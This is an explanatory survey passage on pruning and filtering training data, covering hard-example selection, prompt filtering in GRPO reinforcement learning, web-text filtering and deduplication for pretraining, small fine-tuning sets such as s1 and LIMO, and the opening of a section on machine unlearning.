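Sorscher and colleagues asked in 2022 when it is better to keep hard examples. In their theory, a "student" learns from random inputs labeled by a "teacher", which is a linear rule. With randomly chosen examples, the student's error is inversely proportional to their number, so cutting it to a tenth takes ten times the data. If the student trains on the hardest examples instead, and a larger share of larger pools is removed, the error can fall exponentially or faster with the number of examples kept.

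Removing easy examples requires ranking the examples accurately by difficulty. If the ranking rule is 10 degrees from the true one, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further benefit. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

In the theory, keeping hard examples works better when there are many examples per weight, and keeping easy ones works better when there are few. A student with little data has not yet learned the rough position of the boundary, which easy examples show. Once it has learned this from plenty of data, only hard examples, which lie near the boundary, can refine it. Sorscher and colleagues found the same reversal when they trained a standard network on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes. Earlier researchers had probably missed it because they pruned large data sets.

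The faster fall in error is relative to random subsets of the same size, so it does not mean that a pruned set beats the full one. On ImageNet, the best scoring methods could remove about 20% of the images with roughly the same accuracy, and most of the others did worse. Much more data could be removed when fine-tuning an image model that had already trained on a larger version of ImageNet. Fine-tuning that model on a tenth of CIFAR-10 could match or exceed the accuracy from using all of it, possibly because the model had already learned what it could from most of the easy images.

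### Images that are hard to erase

In *Challenging Forgets*, a study of unlearning, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) report a result that looks like a clear gain from removing easy images. They wanted to find the images whose influence is hardest to remove from a model. Their procedure gives every training image a weight for being in the removed set. It repeatedly trains a model to do badly on the removed set and well on the rest, then shifts the weights toward images that the model still gets right. They removed the images with the highest weights and retrained from scratch, ten times for each setting. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a ResNet-18 network.

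| Share removed | Random images removed | Hardest-to-erase images removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 93.17 ± 0.15 | 93.45 ± 0.17 |
| 5% | 94.51 ± 0.07 | 94.67 ± 0.08 |
| 10% | 94.38 ± 0.15 | 94.66 ± 0.09 |
| 20% | 94.04 ± 0.08 | 94.60 ± 0.08 |

The 0.56-point difference in the last row is far too large to be chance. But both columns are for models trained on 80% of the data, so the difference shows that these images were less useful than random ones, not whether removing them improved the model. Removing 1% also gave lower accuracy than removing 20% in both columns, so those runs probably differed in some other way.

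Fan and colleagues show the accuracy of the model trained on all the data only as a line in a graph. They report beating that line on CIFAR-100 after removing 5% or 10% of the images, but make no such claim for CIFAR-10. The full-data accuracy can be estimated roughly from their other experiments. One unlearning method they tested starts with the full-data model and adjusts only its last layer, which should barely change its accuracy. The adjusted models scored between 94.29% and 94.47% on CIFAR-10, so the full-data model probably scored about 94.4%. Removing the hardest-to-erase 20% would then have gained about 0.2 points. If the adjusted models all came from a single training run, chance variation in that run could account for the difference. On CIFAR-100, the same approach gives about 75.3% for the full data, against 75.36 ± 0.31 after removing 10%.

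The removed images were easy enough that the retrained model classified all of the removed CIFAR-10 images correctly without having trained on them. A model retrained after random removals got 5% to 6% of the removed images wrong. Fan and colleagues could remove up to 34% of CIFAR-10 in this way before the retrained model made mistakes on the removed part, close to the 31.3% that Toneva and colleagues found to be unforgettable. When Fan and colleagues instead removed the 10% of images that were easiest to erase, test accuracy fell to 93.15%, and the retrained model got 43% of those images wrong. Images are therefore hard to erase when the model can learn what they would contribute from the rest of the data.

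The advantage over random removal did not appear with ResNet-50, a deeper version of the same design. Removing the hardest-to-erase 10% gave 94.04 ± 0.30, and removing a random 10% gave 94.17 ± 0.01.

### Possible reasons for a gain

The simplest explanation for the slight improvement that Paul and colleagues found is that their network trained more on the retained images. They kept the number of training steps fixed, so the network saw each retained image twice as often. Sorscher and colleagues report that accuracy often rose when they gave the pruned set as many steps as the full one, although the benefit leveled off before that point. Fan and colleagues instead trained every model for 182 epochs, which gave no extra passes, and their results suggest little or no gain. The improvement that Paul and colleagues found, if real, might therefore also appear after longer training on all the data.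 Testing this would require training on the full set for 400 epochs, so that the network sees every image as often as it saw the retained ones.

Removing easy examples may also make the decision boundary more accurate. In a two-class model trained with cross-entropy loss, the size of an example's gradient with respect to the logit is 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct class. A thousand easy images with a probability of 0.999 therefore have the same total gradient size as two images with a probability of 0.5. Many easy images together can influence the weights, mostly by making the model more confident about what it already gets right. Without them, the boundary can fit the difficult images more closely.

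This effect should fade in long training runs that approach the maximum-margin boundary, because deleting points far from that boundary does not move it. Toneva and colleagues compare forgettable images to the points nearest the boundary. In one experiment, they trained a network alternately on 5,000 unforgettable and 5,000 forgettable images, for 20 epochs at a time. Its accuracy on the unforgettable images hardly fell while it trained on the forgettable ones, but it lost much of its accuracy on the forgettable images while it trained on the unforgettable ones. The network can evidently learn from the hard, forgettable images most of what it learns from the easy ones. This is a better explanation of why removing easy images does little harm than of why it would improve the model.

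Pruning can also change the mix of classes or groups. When Fan and colleagues applied their method to the CelebA portraits, many of the hardest-to-erase pictures showed blond women. Removing some of them weakens the link between blond hair and being female. The balancing experiments in the previous section showed that this can greatly improve accuracy on blond men, even if it lowers average accuracy.

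### When too many easy examples go

The same change in the mix can also do harm. Suppose a data set has 5,000 pictures of cars and 5,000 of cats, and the cars are easier to classify. If pruning removes 4,000 cars and 1,000 cats, cats outnumber cars four to one in what remains. For an ambiguous image, a well-fitted model will estimate the odds of a cat as four times higher than it would with equal classes. If every picture of a class falls below the cutoff, the class disappears from the training data.

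Sorscher and colleagues found that pruning ImageNet with any of the scores they tested made the classes less balanced, which lowered accuracy. They partly rebalanced the classes in all their ImageNet experiments and describe this step as essential. Vysogorets and colleagues also found that existing pruning methods can produce biased classifiers.

Easy examples also show what is typical of a class. Paul and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply at extreme levels of pruning with either of their two scores. They suspect that the few remaining images, all very difficult, no longer represented some sizable groups of test images. Sorscher and colleagues likewise found that, when the initial data set was small, training on the hardest examples did worse than training on a random subset. An image is redundant only while enough similar images remain, so a score computed on the full data set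 becomes less reliable as more images are removed.

### Prompts with no learning signal

An easy photograph still has a small effect on the weights, but in reinforcement learning an easy example can have no effect. This kind of training often uses problems whose answers a program can check. The language model writes several answers to a prompt, the program gives each correct answer a reward of 1 and each wrong answer 0, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely.

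A widely used method for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), with which the company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. It compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. If all eight answers to a prompt are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero. If six of the eight are correct, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25) = 0.433. Each correct answer then has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.58, and each wrong one has −0.75/0.433 = −1.73.

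| Correct answers out of 8 | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer | Total size of the advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 5.29 |
| 6 | 0.58 | −1.73 | 6.93 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 8.00 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 5.29 |
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Some versions divide by the sample standard deviation, which is slightly larger and gives 0.54 and −1.62 for six correct answers. In either version, the model learns nothing about the task from a zero-variance group, which is a group whose rewards are all equal. Some recipes also penalize moving away from the starting model, and that penalty still applies to these groups.

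If the model solves a prompt with probability p, a group of G answers has zero variance with probability pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ. With eight answers, this is 0.8% for p = 0.5, 43% for p = 0.9 and 92% for p = 0.99. A hard prompt with p = 0.01 is as uninformative as an easy one with p = 0.99, because its probability of zero variance is also 92%.

Koyluoglu (2026), in *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, measured how common such prompts are in a collection of 37,970 competition-style mathematics problems. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, answered each problem eight times before any further training. It never solved 34.3% of them and always solved 17.1%, so most of the waste came from problems that were too hard. During training on randomly chosen prompts, increasing the number of answers per prompt from 4 to 32 only halved the share of zero-variance groups, from 62% to 31%.

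Deleting these groups from a batch changes the size of the update but not its direction. If half the groups contribute zero gradient, deleting them doubles the average gradient. This acts much like a higher learning rate, and the Adam optimizer largely cancels the effect. Any benefit has to come from the prompts that replace the deleted groups.

### Filtering prompts and refilling batches

A training method called DAPO drops every zero-variance group after the model has written its answers, then generates answers to new prompts until the batch is full. This step, known as dynamic sampling, adapts to the model as training proceeds, but generating the discarded answers still takes computing time. Testing the model once before training and removing the prompts that it always or never solves takes less.

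Koyluoglu's own method predicts which prompts will be useful. It sorts them into nine groups by how many of eight answers the untrained model got right, and keeps a running estimate of how much the rewards vary in each group. Before each choice, it draws a random value from each estimate and takes a prompt from the group with the highest draw. This procedure, called Thompson sampling, usually picks groups that have recently been informative but occasionally tries others. Of the chosen prompts, 89% were ones the untrained model had solved three, four or five times out of eight.

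The results below compare the methods on 500 held-out problems after 250 training steps, each with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt. The untrained model scored 37.54%.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers generated | Zero-variance groups in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts, chosen at random | 40.24% | 16,000 | 46% |
| Removal once, before training | 41.22% | 16,000 | 18% |
| Thompson sampling | 42.25% | 16,000 | 11% |
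| DAPO | 42.51% | 34,280 | 0% |

Only the method in the second row permanently removes examples from the training set. It removed 51% of the prompts and gained 0.98 points. Each score is the average of two seeds, and single runs have a standard deviation of 0.80 points, so the standard error of this gain is also about 0.80 points and the gain could be due to chance. The batch layout matters as much as the filtering. Random selection from the full collection, with four prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, reached 41.64%. This was higher than the filtered set's score with eight prompts and eight answers per prompt, which takes the same compute.

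The main experiment compared Thompson sampling with random choice in 168 training runs, covering ten batch layouts, at least three learning rates for each method in every layout, and two seeds. With each method at its best learning rate, Thompson sampling scored higher in seven of the ten layouts. The average gain was 0.64 points, or 2.5 standard errors, and the best score rose from 41.64% to 42.94%. Tuning the learning rate separately for each method was important because the best values often differed. In one layout, doubling the learning rate lowered the accuracy of random choice from 40.95% to 36.89%, so a poorly tuned baseline could have made the gain look much larger.

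The share of zero-variance groups that Thompson sampling avoided did not correlate with the accuracy gain across the ten layouts. In the layout with the largest gain, 2.07 points, it avoided 57% of them. In another, it avoided 55% and accuracy fell by 1.36 points. All the losses occurred in layouts with only four prompts per step. Gains were larger when the prompts in a step covered a wider range of difficulty. But when Koyluoglu widened the range in the layout with the largest loss, accuracy rose by only 0.89 points, less than half the increase expected from this pattern. Avoiding useless prompts evidently does not help much if the useful ones in each step are too few or too similar.

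### Faster learning or a better final model

As with In-Run Data Shapley, faster learning need not lead to a better final model, and in Koyluoglu's results it did so only in some cases. In the two mathematics layouts with the largest gains, the lead over random choice remained after 1,000 steps (41.85% against 40.52%, and 42.23% against 41.16%). Random choice had stopped improving by then, so more training of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap.

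With a larger model, Qwen3-4B, the benefit of Thompson sampling depended on batch size. With eight prompts per step, it scored 57.60% after 500 steps, compared with 55.73% without it. With 64 prompts per step, the scores were 57.57% and 57.55%, although Thompson sampling had cut the share of zero-variance groups from 54% to 14%. When about half of 64 prompts are uninformative, roughly 30 useful ones remain, which may be enough for a reliable update. These are single runs, but they suggest that a large batch without Thompson sampling can match a small batch with it, using more compute.

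On programming problems, Thompson sampling matched the best score of random choice with 63% of the answers and finished 1.3 points ahead, at 71.9%. On a financial research task, where a report earns partial credit, it only made training faster. It scored 62.8% after 1,280 answers, close to the 63.2% that random choice reached after 2,816, and did not improve with further training. Only 1.1% of the groups on this task had zero variance, because two reports almost never earned exactly the same credit.

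The gain on mathematics also depends on the training setup. All the mathematics runs trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and doubling the number of added weights cut the gain from 2.01 points to 0.48. Any gain came from greater consistency. Averaged over the ten layouts, the model trained with Thompson sampling solved 15.1% of the test problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% for random choice. Thompson sampling and random choice led to about the same share of problems solved at least once, 75.0% and 75.5% respectively.

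Removing prompts permanently carries a risk that the other methods avoid, because a prompt that gives no training signal now may give one later. Koyluoglu cites a study of search agents in which about 20% of the prompts went from zero reward variance to varied rewards during training. Problems that the model cannot yet solve are the most likely to become useful later, and a filter applied before training discards them along with the easy ones.

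Sorting the prompts also requires generating eight answers to each of the 37,970 problems. That is 303,760 answers, about 19 times the 16,000 in a training run. Sorting can save time overall only if many training runs use the same sorted collection.

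## Filtering text for language models, and fine-tuning on small selected sets

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous amount of text. Much of this text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Developers usually discard most of the archive's text, and DCLM-Baseline, a well-known training set, keeps about 1%. Filtering this heavily usually helps when the training budget is fixed. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) found that a large enough model, trained for long enough, did better on unfiltered web text than on any of the five filtered versions tested.

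### The steps of a filtering pipeline

A pipeline applies the filters that need the least compute first and those that need the most last. *Fine PT-PT Web* (Vinagre, Guerra and colleagues, 2026) reports how much was left after each step in building a collection of European Portuguese text from Portugal's national web archive.

| Step | Documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw archive entries | 5,392 million |
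| Drop Brazilian and adult sites by web address | 3,441 million |
| Extract text from the pages | 1,654 million |
| Apply language and rule-based filters | 731 million |
| Drop near-duplicates within each crawl collection | 148 million |
| Apply a quality classifier, then drop near-duplicates across collections | 24.6 million |

Less than 0.5% of the entries remained, containing 41 billion tokens of text. The rule-based filters reject documents that repeat phrases too often, have too many lines without proper punctuation, or contain fewer than two common Portuguese words. The rules reject whole documents, so a good article can be rejected because of the menus and buttons around it. Vinagre and colleagues therefore deleted very short lines and repeated lines before applying the rules. In a test on one collection, this raised the number of documents that passed from 9.19 million to 10.94 million.

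They also measured how well four existing language models could predict the rejected text. Documents that broke the punctuation and wording rules were harder to predict than the final collection, while documents rejected for repetition were the easiest of all. Repetitive pages resemble the easy images in the previous section because a model soon learns to continue a repeated phrase and gains little from seeing more of it. These measurements don't show that removing the rejected text improves a model.

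### Duplicates

The archive revisits many news sites every day, and dropping near-duplicates within each collection removed 80% of the documents that had passed the rules. Comparing every pair of 731 million documents would be impractical, so pipelines use MinHash, which splits each document into short overlapping sequences of words, turns each into a number with a hash function, and records the smallest number. Repeating this with many hash functions gives the document a short signature. The chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals the share of their combined sequences that appear in both, so near-copies have nearly identical signatures.

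A page with 1,000 copies in the training data has 1,000 times the weight of a page with one. Deleting 999 of them therefore reweights the data, and not always in the best way, because people tend to copy text that matters as well as spam. Vinagre and colleagues store a weight for each document they retain. The weight rises with the document's number of copies, up to a cap, so that users can restore some of the repetition.

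The main evidence that deduplication helps comes from *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee and colleagues, 2022). Vinagre and colleagues summarize it as showing that deduplication consistently improves models and reduces memorization. Their own memorization test is less informative. They gave a model trained on an early version of the Portuguese collection the first halves of 1,000 documents, and in 99% of cases it reproduced at most six consecutive words of the real continuation. But the model it was built from did about equally well, and they did not compare their model with one trained with the duplicates included.

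### Gains at a fixed budget

When the number of training steps is fixed, filtering out junk lets a model train on more useful text. If a fifth of the tokens in a pool are useful, a model trained on 100 billion tokens chosen at random trains on about 20 billion useful ones. With perfect filtering, all 100 billion would be useful, though some might be repeats. The 25% speedup from In-Run Data Shapley was a gain of this kind.

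Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, tested filtering with equal computing. A large language model grades text from 0 to 5, but grading billions of documents would cost too much, so the researchers group similar text into a tree of clusters and have the model grade up to 100 sampled pieces from a cluster. If the average grade is clearly high or low, they keep or discard the whole cluster. Otherwise, they split it and grade samples from the parts. The large model reads less than 10% of the text.

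They trained models with 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch, each on 172 billion tokens from one of three web collections. The text was chosen either by the filter or at random. Filtering raised the average score on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) by 1% to 5% in relative terms, so a score of 40% would rise by at most 2 points. Each score is an average over the last ten saved copies of the model, which smooths it but does not measure the variation between random seeds.

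One of the three collections, C4, contains only 173 billion tokens. Unless the training runs repeated the filtered text, the filter must have removed almost nothing from C4, so any gain there is hard to explain.

The gains also varied by benchmark. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the new filter's relative gain was 10% to 14%, depending on the grading instructions, but on questions about social situations it was below 2%. Busa-Fekete and colleagues also tested an older classifier that selects educational text. Its gain was 11% on ARC, but its average change across the other seven benchmarks was almost exactly zero. They call their comparison of the two filters inconclusive because different language models did the grading.

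Repeating good text can be better than adding new text of ordinary quality. Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *Repetition over Diversity*, tested this in German, which has far less web text than English. They used classifiers to find pages that were coherent, informative or educational, then trained models with 350 million weights on 100 billion tokens each, repeating the smaller sets to reach that total.

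| Training text | Different tokens | Passes | Average score on six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pages | 100 billion | 1 | 34.35 |
| Coherent pages | 100 billion | 1 | 36.48 |
| Informative pages | 65 billion | 1.5 | 38.04 |
| Educational pages | 33 billion | 3.0 | 38.62 |
| Pages that pass all three filters | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.24 |
| An earlier filter, AA High | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.14 |

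The strictest set beat random pages by 4.89 points, and by 5.14 points with a model of 1 billion weights. It kept a clear lead when the budget doubled to 200 billion tokens, or 7.2 passes. A model trained on random pages for the first half and on the strictest set for the second half scored only 37.64, so starting with random pages did not help.

The comparison is slightly uneven because each set had its own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The tokenizer for the strictest set used fewer tokens per word, so the model trained on that set read about 13% more words. The extra words cannot explain much of the gain, because doubling the training on the same set added only 0.92 points.

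The filter in the last row of the table did worse than random selection. Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute this to the weaker models that graded its pages. Its pages are also short, averaging 296 tokens against 786 for random pages.

### What a quality classifier selects

The usual quality filter needs a small set of trusted text, such as encyclopedia articles or good answers to questions. Developers train a classifier to tell this text from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages it rates as most like the trusted set. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Apple, found that the filtered text often does not resemble the trusted text.

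The reason is that an ideal classifier ranks a page by the ratio

(how common such pages are in the trusted set) / (how common they are on the web).

Suppose plain factual articles make up 10% of the trusted set and 10% of the web, while worked science problems make up 2% of the trusted set and 0.1% of the web. The ratio of trusted share to web share is 1 for the articles and 20 for the science problems. A strict filter keeps the science problems and drops the articles, although articles are five times as common in the trusted set.

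Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million weights on filtered web text, using several trusted sets and levels of strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy on the ARC-Easy benchmark. For every trusted set except ARC-Easy, the models' loss when predicting the trusted text first fell and then rose as the filter became stricter. With two of the sets, strict filtering gave a higher loss than no filtering.

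To find out why, they divided one trusted set into ten parts by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the loss fell steadily on the highest-scoring part and rose sharply on the lowest-scoring part. The classifier was in effect filtering the trusted set too, and the part it scored highest was the most similar to the benchmark questions. Whether filtering improved the model therefore depends on the test, since it did on school science questions but often did not on the trusted text as a whole.

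In another experiment, Nait Saada and colleagues took the fifth of the web that a first classifier rated highest and used it as a large new trusted set. A model trained on this set scored 50.1%. They then trained a second classifier to recognize the set and kept the 1% of the web it rated highest. A model trained on that 1% scored 53.8%. They conclude that filtered text can be better than the trusted text used to train the filter. Since the trusted text here was itself filtered web text, the result could also mean that a stricter filter worked better than a looser one.

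They also tested whether clean text can prepare a model for dirty text better than dirty text does. They made mixtures in which a varying share of the documents had their tokens in random order. In most cases, training on a cleaner mixture gave a lower loss on a dirtier one than training on the dirtier mixture itself. If training were perfect, a model would do best by training on the kind of text it will face. Real training is imperfect, and clean text is easier to learn from. The fitted trends suggest that this advantage applies to fewer mixtures as training gets longer. Web text ranked by a quality classifier showed no such pattern.

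### Training without a filter

The studies above all stopped training early relative to the amount of text available. Mohri and colleagues asked which training set gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute. For each set, they varied the number of weights and training steps and took the lowest loss. They drew 670 million random tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl and applied five filters.

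| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million |
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Little repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb: the three rules above and similar ones | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb, deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

Each filtered set is a subset of the full pool, so the comparison directly measures the effect of removal. The test text came from three cleaner collections, including one of educational pages, so the test should have favored the filters.

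A model with 15 million weights did worse when trained on the full pool than on any of the first four filtered sets, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 100 billion tokens of training. With 330 million weights or more, models trained on the full pool did worse at first but eventually did better than those trained on any of the five filtered sets, and larger models reached this point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a model with 1 billion weights trained on the full pool. Results on question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

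The full pool still gave better results when Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, about seven times what the pool itself could supply. They did this to address the objection that 14 million tokens is too little text for any model of this size.

The amount of training needed rises much faster than the size of the pool. A model with 1 billion weights needed about one pass over the 670-million-token pool to do better than it could on the RefinedWeb subset. It needed about three passes over a pool of 2 billion tokens and about ten over a pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million weights eventually did better on the smallest pool than on its filtered version, but it never did so on the largest pool.

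This probably explains why the German study reached the opposite result. At 786 tokens per page, its full pool of 496 million pages holds about 390 billion tokens. If German text follows the same trend, a model with 1 billion weights would need more than ten passes over the pool, or about 4 trillion tokens, before unfiltered text could give better results than filtered text. The study's longest runs used 200 billion tokens, about half a pass.

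### Adding junk on purpose

Mohri and colleagues also added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token pool: strings of made-up words drawn at random from a list of 10,000, and extra web pages with their words shuffled. At most, there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text.

Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model, and the damage shrank as the models grew. At 330 million weights, the models trained on shuffled mixtures overtook the one trained on the clean pool after about 11 billion tokens, except for the model trained on the most extreme mixture, which was still improving when its run ended. Random strings mostly brought no gain.

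Shuffled pages can help because they still contain information. A page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together when its words are out of order, and the clean pool did not include these pages. The one clear exception to the gain was the first token of a document, where the model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage because it had no earlier words from which to tell whether the text was shuffled.

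### Why a larger model can tolerate junk

A simple theory explains why size matters. Suppose that a linear model has to learn several tasks, such as predicting useful text and predicting junk, and that the inputs show which task is which. The model's rank r is the number of separate input-output patterns it can represent. Mohri and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the lowest possible loss is

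σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ + noise,

where k is the number of separate patterns and each σ² measures how much one pattern contributes to the average loss, from largest to smallest. The model learns the r largest patterns and misses the rest.

Suppose two tasks have unrelated outputs of equal size, and junk makes up 80% of the data and useful text 20%. The values of σ² are then 0.8 and 0.2. A model of rank 1 lowers its average loss most by learning the junk, so it learns nothing about the useful text. If the junk is removed, the same model learns the useful text perfectly. A model of rank 2 learns both tasks perfectly, so removing the junk does not improve it.

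The theory assumes that networks are linear and that junk is perfectly separate from useful text, and neither is true in practice. It also assumes unlimited data, so it explains why junk stops harming a large model but not why shuffled pages improve one.

### False and toxic text

Making a model larger does not stop it from learning errors from text that looks reliable. Mohri and colleagues expect a model trained on enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn the wrong capital. Nothing in such a sentence marks it as junk, so the model cannot treat it as a separate task.

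They analyze this case with a model that answers each question by a weighted vote of similar training examples. Let P be the share of the vote for the right answer, t the share of correct examples that a filter keeps, and w the share of wrong ones that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on that question by

−ln(P + (1 − P) × w/t).

If 90% of the examples correctly give Paris as the answer, a filter that keeps half of the correct examples and a tenth of the wrong ones raises that share to 97.8%. A filter that keeps a tenth of the correct examples and a fifth of the wrong ones lowers it to 81.8%. Filtering for style can also lower the share if false pages happen to be well written.

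To estimate how common false text is, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects. A language model judged whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the other subjects had similar or better ratios. In the voting model, even perfect filtering could help only a little with such data. But they chose subjects with rare keywords, so the ratios are weak evidence about topics where false claims are popular.

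Toxic text is a different case because a developer may want a model to recognize it without producing it. Mohri and colleagues cite *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Kenneth Li and others, 2025), which argues that pretraining on toxic text improves a model's internal representations and so makes toxic behavior easier to remove later.

### The computing needed for the whole web

Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their Common Crawl version would start to beat training on its RefinedWeb subset at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs of 2025, and ten times one forecast for 2030. Two methods gave similar totals, one assuming 600 training tokens per weight and the other assuming four passes over the data. With the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the first method implies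 a model of about 17 trillion weights, trained on the whole pool about 42 times.

The estimate extends a trend from pools of at most 10 billion tokens to one 24,000 times larger. It also leaves out duplicates almost entirely, because the 670-million-token sample holds only about one page in 360,000 from the full crawl. Even a page with 1,000 copies in the crawl would probably not appear in the sample. The experiments therefore give little reason to stop removing duplicates, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is the limiting factor.

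### Fine-tuning on a thousand examples

Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a much smaller set, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems. In early 2025, two projects reported strong results from about 1,000 examples each, and people often cite them as proof that less data is better.

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) began with 59,029 questions and had a Google Gemini model write out its reasoning for each. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two smaller models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they picked 1,000 across 50 subject areas, favoring long solutions. They did not require the answers to be correct, and an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the final 1,000 correct.

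They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion weights, on different selections. They tested the results mainly on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. They also used MATH500, which has 500 easier problems, and GPQA Diamond, which has 198 advanced science questions.

| Fine-tuning set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
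| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen by all criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The model trained on the full set of 59,000 examples solved one more of the 30 AIME problems than the model trained on the small set. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 13.3 points in favor of the small set to 20 points in favor of the full one, so this test doesn't show which set is better. People usually quote a higher score for the small set, 56.7% against the full set's 53.3%, but that score comes from giving the small-set model extra time to reason, which the full-set model did not get. Whenever the small-set model was about to stop, the software added the word "Wait" and made it continue.

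Muennighoff and colleagues say that the full set offers no substantial gain for the extra GPU time, which was 394 hours against 7. They do not claim that the small set is better. The small set's advantage over random examples is larger, at four problems, but some of it may come from length, as it did in *DeGMatch*. The selection favored long solutions, so the chosen 1,000 probably contain more text than a random 1,000.

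*LIMR* (2025), which uses reinforcement learning, also compares a selection with the full set it came from. It reports that training on 1,389 selected problems matched or beat training on all 8,523 on several mathematics benchmarks. As in Koyluoglu's experiments, this may mean only that many of the other problems gave little training signal.

### LIMO and the larger data sets

The other project, *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025), reported a much larger advantage for a small set. It compared fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 817 examples with fine-tuning it on each of two much larger public collections.

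| Fine-tuning set | Examples | AIME 2024 | Average over ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.5% | 49.9% |
| NuminaMath | 100,000 | 6.5% | 32.3% |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 50.2% | 58.3% |
| LIMO | 817 | 57.1% | 72.8% |

The table compares different data as well as different amounts, because the 817 examples were not selected from either larger collection. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of problems and looked for ones that strong reasoning models often failed to solve. They then chose detailed solutions that include checks of their steps. OpenThoughts covers programming, science and puzzles as well as mathematics.

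The table shows that fine-tuning data can do harm. The model performed worse after fine-tuning on 100,000 NuminaMath examples than with no fine-tuning, which Ye and colleagues attribute to uncurated solutions. Fine-tuning on OpenThoughts raised the average score but lowered the scores on three of the ten benchmarks by 5 to 18 points, and two of those three were in Chinese.

Two smaller experiments in the same paper held the number of examples fixed. In one, training on the best-written solutions to 500 problems gave a score about 15 points higher on AIME than training on the worst-written solutions to the same problems. In the other, training on 500 random problems from past AIME contests, with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, gave 51.5%, slightly more than training on the 114,000 OpenThoughts examples. These problems were selected only by contest, so similarity to the test may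 explain much of LIMO's advantage.

Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples are enough because the model has already learned the mathematics from an enormous amount of pretraining data and only needs to be shown how to use it. They fine-tuned an older Qwen model of the same size, with less mathematics in its pretraining data, on the same 817 examples, and it scored only 10.0% on AIME.

### The hardest problems

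Additional examples appear to help more on the hardest competition problems. Dohmatob and colleagues reprint results from Sun and colleagues (2025) for the same base model on hard AIME questions. The model solved 1.0% without fine-tuning, 28.4% after 1,000 examples, 35.4% after 2,000 and 52.1% after 10,000. It solved 47.9% after 114,000 examples and 64.9% after a million.

These sets also differ in source as well as size. The 1,000 examples come from OpenR1-Math, and the two largest sets come from the OpenThinker project. The drop between 10,000 and 114,000 examples suggests that the source matters too. Still, the gap between 28.4% and 64.9% is far larger than any gap in the s1 comparison.

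Dohmatob and colleagues say the contrast arises because the base model is strong on typical problems, where a few hard examples are enough, and weak on the hardest ones, where it needs more data. However, their evidence for typical problems includes the s1 scores of 56.7% and 53.3%, and the model had the extra reasoning time only for the first. They also compare scores from *s1* and *LIMO*, although the two papers tested differently. The unmodified Qwen model scored 26.7% on AIME in *s1* and 16.5% in *LIMO*, a gap three times as large as the one between the two s1 scores.

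## Erasing data from a trained model, and forgetting in order to relearn

Most of the gains described so far came from removing data and training a new model. Retraining a large model takes too much computation to repeat whenever someone finds a bad batch of labels or asks a company to delete their records. Unlearning alters the trained model instead. It usually lowers accuracy on the retained data, sometimes severely. Accuracy can rise when the removed data were wrong, but unlearning often includes extra training, which can raise accuracy by itself.

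### A push and a pull

Most unlearning methods combine two kinds of update. One pushes the model away from the removed data by running training in reverse, so that each step raises the loss on those examples. The other pulls it toward the retained data by ordinary training. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* gives a common version, which minimizes

α × (average loss on retained data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on removed data),

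where α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the retained data.

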